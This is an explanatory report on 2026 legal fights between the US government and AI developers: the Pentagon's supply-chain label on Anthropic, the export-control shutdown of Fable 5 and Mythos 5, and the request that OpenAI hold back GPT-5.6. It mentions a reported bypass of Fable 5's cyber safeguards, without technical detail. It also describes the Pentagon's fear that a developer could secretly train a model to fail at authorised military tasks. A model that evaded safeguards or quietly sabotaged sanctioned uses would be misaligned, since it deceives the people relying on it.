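| What the official must fear | That "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | That "any person" may sabotage or manipulate information technology the agency buys |
| Advice needed first | A joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition and information chiefs, based on a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary | A joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs |
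| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none before the decision | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency may postpone if national security is urgently at stake |
| Notice to Congress | Yes, including the milder measures considered and why they would not do | Yes |
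| Where to sue | A federal district court, under the APA | The federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Lin suggested that section 3252 gives suppliers no warning because Congress expected most of them to be foreign enemies with no constitutional right to a hearing. The internal steps are supposed to make up for this. An intelligence official with no stake in the contract assesses the risk, and Congress can see whether the Pentagon considered milder measures. The section does not let the secretary ban a supplier from other agencies or make contractors cut all ties with it.

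Section 4713 normally lets the supplier respond before the agency decides, but in an urgent case the agency can act at once and hear the supplier later. Anthropic waited about three months. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the company told the court on 4 June that it had received the government's decision on reconsideration.

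### The Defense Production Act

President Biden had used the Defense Production Act to demand information from AI developers. The Act's first title goes further, letting the President require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other orders. The government need not show that the company has done anything wrong, and wilful refusal is a crime. An administration could plausibly use this power to stop an AI company from ending its work with the military.

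Whether it could also have removed Anthropic's two restrictions is much less clear. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have answered that Anthropic had already relaxed the policy for military customers, so its terms were not fixed. No court had to decide because, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply-chain label by the Friday of the deadline.

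Officials may consider priority orders of this kind again. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists them among the tools officials might use if a leading developer refused to allow certain uses, and argues that the government's attitude will probably harden once the military cannot do without a model.

The threat hurt the government's case because, to use the Act against Anthropic, officials would have had to treat its services as essential to national defence. Three days later, they called the company a danger to national defence. It would make little sense to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software to the armed forces, although a government can reasonably worry about relying on a supplier it cannot control.

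### The district court rules for Anthropic

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because each statute sends challenges to a different court. Lin heard the case about section 3252 and the two social media posts. On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side while a case continues. Lin found that Anthropic would probably win on the statute, the APA, the First Amendment and due process. The injunction stopped the agencies from carrying out the President's order, Hegseth's order or the section 3252 designation. It did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or prevent the Pentagon from switching suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported that Lin put the injunction on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

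In August, Lin's final ruling confirmed all four findings on a fuller record. Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the intelligence under secretary. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure, and the six identical letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of such measures that the law requires.

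For the APA claim, Hegseth's post to contractors had to count as final agency action. The government conceded that no statute supported the order and urged Lin not to take the post literally, arguing that Hegseth plainly had no power to issue such an order. Lin held that the post was final because it came from the head of the department, took effect immediately and threatened contractors with the loss of military business. Lin also reasoned that if an order escaped review because the official had no authority to give it, the courts could never correct the worst abuses.

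Lin also found the designation arbitrary, partly because the government's reasons kept changing. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version first. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin inferred that officials had put together the reasons after Hegseth announced the decision.

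For the First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the sanctions. Much of the evidence came from the officials' own words. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing also supported the claim. The two restrictions had been in force for about two years with no recorded supply-chain concern, and the sanctions came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

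The government replied that it would have viewed Anthropic the same way if the company had refused in private. Lin did not believe this, because the government had also argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude whatever the contract allowed. On that reasoning, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company. Lin also pointed to Michael's friendly email of 4 March and to the government's later work with Anthropic on Mythos. News reports said the NSA had begun to use Mythos by about mid-April. In May, Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and adopt new Anthropic models.

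The due process ruling is the most useful one for judging fast decisions. In an emergency, governments can act first and hear objections later, for example to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before it disappears. Lin found no such urgency. A few days earlier, the Washington appeals court had held that Hesai, a Chinese company on a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies", should have had notice and a chance to reply, and Lin saw no reason to give an American company less. A short exchange of letters would also have improved the decision, because the Pentagon's main fear rested on a mistake about how Claude works that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

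Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had exceeded the powers of the office. Lin rejected it partly because of *Dalton v. Specter*, a case about military base closures. The loss made little practical difference because the President was not a defendant and Lin could still stop the agencies from carrying out the order.

### The appeals court defers to the Pentagon

The government argued throughout that the military may choose its suppliers, which nobody, including Anthropic, disputed. The government also argued that judges should show the greatest deference to its predictions of supply-chain risk, because these draw on military expertise. Lin accepted that courts owe deference on national security but, quoting the Supreme Court, denied that this means "abdication of the judicial role". In Lin's view, even under the greatest deference the government needed some reason to expect sabotage,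 and it had offered only its distrust of a critic.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier of vital AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and had filed a brief supporting the government. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, considered the sanctions plain retaliation.

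The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more receptive to the government when it heard Anthropic's challenge to the designation under section 4713. On 8 April it refused to suspend the label while the case continued, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

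At a hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify the label. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) noted that Trump had appointed both. On 25 September, Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses that the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion.

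The fear has some technical basis. No test can show everything a model will do, so a developer that objected to some military use could in principle train a later version to fail at it. But this is true of every developer, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. The two courts disagreed about what made Anthropic different. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably expect the company to act on its objections in secret. Lin saw a company that had stated its objections openly and offered to leave.

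The wording of the statutes may account for part of the difference, since "any person" covers a domestic critic more easily than "an adversary" does. Kevin Frazier doubts that the wording justifies the result. His *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves all contractors less sure what might count as a supply-chain risk.

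On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

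As of early December, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of defence work under section 4713. The D.C. Circuit did not review Lin's separate ruling against the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. The government appealed the March injunction to a different appeals court, in San Francisco, which paused the appeal at both sides' request to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

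### Review after the damage

Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of the President's post. Lin's August ruling records that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and that one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had ended contracts and frozen partnerships without clear guidance on what the order covered. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

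The injunction came 27 days after the posts, which is quick for a lawsuit of this size. Anthropic recovered well enough that the government cited its growing revenue as proof that the label had done no harm. A small company might not have survived 27 days or afforded two federal lawsuits at once. The other court took until late September, after the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude would have passed.

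Anthropic's case also depended on the government's written record. Officials had issued the orders in posts and cited the statutes in letters, and Michael's memo gave reasons that a judge could check against the evidence. If Pentagon officials had instead telephoned contractors and suggested that they drop Claude, Anthropic could still have alleged retaliation, but it would have struggled to prove who said what. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce even Hegseth's public order by "quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that ignored it. When Lin asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

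Officials could conclude from Lin's ruling that applying pressure without an order is safer. The D.C. Circuit's decision gives them less reason to think so, because it let the Pentagon keep a written exclusion it had prepared in less than a week.

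## An export-control letter takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

While both supply-chain lawsuits were pending, the government used a different power against Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days and ended before any court could rule on them.

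The two models were one system with different restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the restricted programme it had started in April.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
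| By 12 June | The government learns of a report by Amazon researchers about a way around Fable 5's safeguards; officials reportedly ask Anthropic to pause |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern | The Commerce Department's letter arrives, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide within hours |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 18 June | Four members of the House, two from each party, send the department twelve questions |
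| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | A second letter lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

### Two accounts of the days before the letter

Everyone involved agrees that the Amazon report set off the dispute. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it is unlikely to exaggerate a fault in Fable. The two sides disagree about how serious the fault was and what officials did about it before sending the letter.

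David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused when officials then asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export control as a reluctant last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official similarly told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause.

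On the evening of the letter, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said that the flaws this had exposed in other software were minor and already known, and that publicly available models could find them too. It called the order a misunderstanding. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source familiar with Anthropic who told Fortune that the company was given 90 minutes to comply and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. The same story reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon's finding was narrow. If those calls came before the letter, Anthropic knew that officials were worried, even if nobody had told it that national security was at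 stake.

In Sacks's account, Anthropic had an informal hearing and turned down a request that would have made the order unnecessary. But a company may lawfully refuse a voluntary request, and no public record shows what evidence officials offered or what fix would have satisfied them. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), the four House members asked when and through what channel officials first raised their concerns, and whether Anthropic had learned the factual basis for them and had a chance to fix anything.

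Anthropic later published more detail than the government did about how serious the bypass was. It reported that many less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone in government who had the report could repeat the comparison.

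Even a perfect comparison might not have settled the argument, because the two sides may have applied different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do more than it could already do with other tools. Anthropic's defence depends on this test. Under a capability test, officials restrict a model because it has a dangerous ability, whatever else is on the market. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, thinks critics dismiss the capability test too easily, since nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. It is also easier to administer, because officials need not track what every rival model can do. But it would justify controls on almost any frontier model, because nearly every one has some ability that an official could call sensitive. The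 department did not say in its letter which test it had used.

The reported motives also differed. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Hoefer mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it. Anthropic could repair a faulty safeguard but could do little about slow patching in federal agencies, so it needed to know which of these problems it was supposed to solve.

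Some observers suspected that the real motive was the government's quarrel with Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why the Commerce Department had singled out this company. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability, and that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon was right to expel Anthropic. But the evidence for retaliation is weaker than in the supply-chain case, where officials had complained in writing about the company's public statements. This time, the Commerce Department negotiated with Anthropic every day and lifted the controls within three weeks.

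### The shutdown and the way back

*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed an individual licence before letting foreign nationals use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. They applied to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

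Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it went offline. Anthropic said it was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access, including Americans, whom the letter did not mention. Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Transformer argued that the government had wanted to block Fable for everyone and had used export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. The official's talk of locking the model down supports that reading. If it is right, officials used a rule about foreigners to impose a domestic ban that no statute clearly let them order.

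Lutnick sent the second letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Lutnick cited "significant progress" and wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex listed the organisations. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that, according to the letter, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, with no further detail. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to reinstate the licence requirement, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

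The letter left Fable 5 under control for four more days. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, but it was also the one anybody could sign up for. The order in which the models came back suggests officials cared more about knowing who the users were than about their nationality.

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It reported that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, quick warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused an earlier request to fix the problem, it did so less than three weeks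 after the letter because of the pressure the letter created.

Neither side called the promises a condition of lifting the controls, but Anthropic had little room to refuse while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. For these 18 days, Anthropic was subject to the de facto licensing that Sacks had reportedly warned the President about in May.

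### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President broad power over exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Earlier export-control statutes expired unless Congress renewed them, but this one has no end date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* points out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

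BIS usually controls a product by adding it to a published list. An "is informed" letter is quicker because its licence requirement binds one company as soon as the letter arrives. According to Just Security, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and public rules often follow. Secrecy makes sense in those cases because a public notice would warn the buyer. It made much less sense in June, when the shutdown made it obvious worldwide that something had happened.

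Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" and works in two steps:

1. Several agencies together identify technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider whether other countries are developing the same thing and whether controls would work, and the process must include a notice and comment period.
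2. The commerce secretary then sets controls on the technologies so identified. These can include interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

Under this section, the department can therefore send a letter quickly, but only for a technology that has already been through the slow interagency and public process. The four House members asked whether the department had completed that process before it treated Fable and Mythos as emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip the process.

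The second ground is section 744.22 of the regulations, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) text *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will support military intelligence in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with countries in the strictest export-control groups. The section defines "military-intelligence end use" narrowly, as developing, making, running or repairing certain military items in support of an armed service's intelligence arm. BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic could not have expected to get a licence just by applying.

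This power poorly fits an order that covered a Canadian programmer or a British government tester. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of section odd and notes that the department never explained in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown is more sympathetic. It accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the department some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for a control on every foreign person regardless of country.

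The letter's breadth is hard to justify by the risk of users faking their location, because the letter did not restrict American users. A Russian intelligence officer could easily get around a ban limited to the listed countries by signing up for an online service as a customer in Toronto, but could also get around the broader ban by posing as a customer in Chicago.

The department also needed the "deemed exports" rule to reach foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer shows controlled design documents to a French colleague in Boston, the law treats the documents as exported to France. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

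### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

Suppose somebody in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, and Anthropic's computers run the model and send back text. The licence requirement applies only if Anthropic has exported something the regulations cover by doing this, which could be the model's weights, the use of the model, or the text of the reply.

The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein considers them the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might be best able to repair the safeguards.

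The letter went further and restricted any use of the models by foreigners, which is the hardest part for the department to justify. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that letting a foreign customer run software over the internet is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the software or its source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely rely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that merely "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it. A Fable user receives answers but not the weights, design or code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that BIS did not already have this power, though courts treat an unfinished bill as weak evidence of what an existing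 law means.

The government's best available reply relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. A rival can use it to copy much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek distil its models. On this argument, if access lets a foreign laboratory rebuild the technology, giving access amounts to releasing it.

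The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations expressly say that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. Evidently, the possibility of laborious extraction isn't enough to make access a deemed export. That seems right for ordinary customers, who extract nothing. It is less convincing for a laboratory that is distilling a model on a large scale, but the department could have written a letter covering only those customers.

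Rozenshtein suggests that some of the models' replies could themselves count as controlled technology, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks. If Fable gave a user in Moscow working instructions for such a tool, that would be as much an export as if Anthropic had emailed a manual. This is the government's most promising theory because the user plainly receives the reply, so the problem of release doesn't arise.

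However, this theory would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. The letter named the models but did not specify a category of replies or a controlled item that the replies would help someone build. The great majority of answers about recipes or spreadsheets would fall outside the theory. To justify blocking every reply, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous replies from the rest, the factual question the two sides were already arguing about.

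Anthropic might also have claimed an exemption. The Act forbids the commerce secretary to control "informational materials", such as books and films, and the regulations exclude software that is already widely available to the public. According to the Harvard essay, the second exclusion gives Anthropic a plausible way out. But Anthropic would then have to maintain that it has widely distributed the model to the public, which is hard to reconcile with its best argument on release, that users never receive the model.

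Under the existing rules, the department could probably control the weights and perhaps some dangerous replies, but it had little support for controlling ordinary use. As a more orderly option, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify which technical features worry it and publish a control in a temporary category that the regulations reserve for new technologies, so that every developer could see what was controlled. The Biden administration had published a control on model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May as a burden on American innovation.

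### What a court could still review

A company that received such a letter from most other agencies could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) and argue that the decision was arbitrary. Judge Rita Lin accepted that argument against the Pentagon's supply-chain label. But Congress has ruled out such suits over export-control decisions. *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, provides that functions exercised under the export-control law "shall not be subject to" most of the APA, including its sections on notice and comment and on court review.

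The section has two exceptions, both about penalties. The government generally has to offer a hearing before it fines anyone for breaking the export rules. Anthropic could therefore have gotten a hearing by ignoring the letter and waiting for the department to try to fine it, but few companies would risk that when the same violation can be a crime. The exemption also leaves the Freedom of Information Act in force, although that law has its own exceptions for national security and confidential business information.

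Two kinds of lawsuit remain. A company can claim that the government violated the Constitution, such as by taking away its business without due process or punishing it for its opinions. It can also claim that officials acted *ultra vires*, or entirely outside the powers Congress gave them. FedEx tried both approaches against the export regulations and lost. It objected that it could be liable for delivering parcels with forbidden contents even though it handled far too many to inspect. Anthropic has a similar problem because it cannot check its users' nationality. Law360's *Commerce Regs Didn't Infringe FedEx's Rights, Judge Says* reported that the trial judge thought the regulations "easily satisfy" the constitutional standard. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, and held that an *ultra vires* claim succeeds only if an agency has plainly exceeded its powers and broken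 a clear, specific prohibition.

That test favours officials whenever a statute is ambiguous. A judge might well think that using a chatbot isn't an export and still find the department's reading too arguable to count as a plain violation. A challenger would do better to rely on the Act's explicit provisions, such as the notice and comment period in section 4817 and the ban on controlling informational materials. An article on Lawfare took this approach to the administration's demand for a share of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China, arguing that companies and states could sue because the Act expressly forbids it.

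### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June letter, but Anthropic did not. The company was negotiating daily with the department that could restore its models, and it publicly thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to an AI model in the cloud, and that every frontier model can review code for flaws.

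MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists three laws that Legion accused the government of exceeding: the Export Control Reform Act, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the President restrict foreign transactions in a national emergency. The APA claim had to overcome the exemption in section 4821. Legion could argue that the exemption protects only functions exercised under the export-control law, and that a department regulating something other than exports is not exercising such a function. The government could answer that the exemption would then disappear whenever a plaintiff alleged a legal mistake, which is when it is supposed to apply.

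The IEEPA claim came four months after the Supreme Court read that statute narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits as the emergencies. On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that the statute's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs in peacetime (Arnold & Porter, *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open*, 2026).

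The ruling offers opponents of the June letter an argument from the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear language from Congress before they accept that it gave the executive a power of great economic or political importance. A challenger could argue that Congress would have been much more explicit if it had meant an export law to let one official switch off a service for hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had nothing to do with the security concern.

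The argument has two weaknesses. First, King, Farah and Clark (2026) reported in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* that only three of the Court's conservative justices, short of a majority, found that the tariffs violated the doctrine. The others who voted against the tariffs relied on the ordinary meaning of the text. Second, the June letter rested on the Export Control Reform Act, which expressly mentions licences, exports and private notices, whereas IEEPA does not mention tariffs. The tariff ruling is probably more useful as evidence that the justices will read a trade statute's wording closely even when the President invokes an emergency, and a close reading of "release" would help Legion's side.

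No judge decided the case, because Legion dropped the lawsuit after the department lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Courts sometimes hear a dispute about an order that has ended if the government is likely to repeat it and each order is too short for review, but someone has to keep the case going. The export controls lasted 18 days, nine fewer than Anthropic had needed to win its injunction against the supply-chain orders.

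### Kessler defends the letter in Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave the fullest official explanation in July, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the bureau's budget. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that no interagency review had taken place before the letter went out, and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal agreement.

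That fairly describes section 744.22, which mentions only BIS, but it is a weaker answer to the letter's other ground, section 4817. Section 4817 requires several agencies to identify a technology together before the commerce secretary may control it, and it involves the secretaries of defence and state when the commerce secretary decides how strict the control should be. Unless the agencies had already identified AI models in this way, the department had to rely on section 744.22 for the whole order, including the parts unrelated to China or Russia.

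Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, adding that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. A call could still have prompted that evaluation. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so any evaluation of a newly reported bypass must have been quick.

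When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. But Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Such safeguards may still be too weak for a model this capable, and Anthropic chose which of the researchers' opinions to pass on. Publishing CAISI's assessment, with the dangerous details removed, would let outsiders judge whether it supported the order.

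Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, since the testing process in the President's order of 2 June is voluntary. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers who skip the process are now aware of them. A company deciding whether to share a model now has to consider that refusing might bring a letter with 90 minutes to comply and a presumption against any licence. Legal doubts about the June letter do little to weaken that threat, because the company would almost certainly lose its product before a court could rule.

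Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reported that Under Secretary Kessler described the controls as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. Yet at the same hearing Kessler doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security", and the bureau was asking for a 147% increase in its enforcement budget, to $301 million. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone. Some Republicans also wondered whether the bureau would do better to write rules in advance.

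Five Democratic senators made the same point in a letter to Lutnick and other officials on 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that the security concerns might have been real but warned that unpredictable shutdowns would drive customers to Chinese models. Their main evidence was that one Chinese AI laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June suspension, which is evidence of what investors expected but not of whether any customer switched. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days on how a company could get notice, submit technical evidence and appeal. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, formally or informally, to change a model and mention an export control as the alternative, and how officials record these requests.

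## The government asks OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had already complied with an informal government request by the time the five senators asked in August how officials record such requests. In late June 2026, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved customers. OpenAI agreed under protest and released the model to everyone two weeks later. The White House then said that OpenAI had never needed permission.

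### Thirteen days of limited release

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* named the two offices as the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to the article, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The letter to Anthropic had come three days after its models went on sale. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure it had adequate safeguards. That week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had sent the letter to Anthropic. Lutnick reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

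Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and thought it might have to release the model in stages. The company had not expected the government to approve each customer or to allow only about 20 at launch.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June 2026, introduced three versions: Sol, the most powerful, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The restrictions covered all three. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI did not disclose which organisations had access, or even what kinds.

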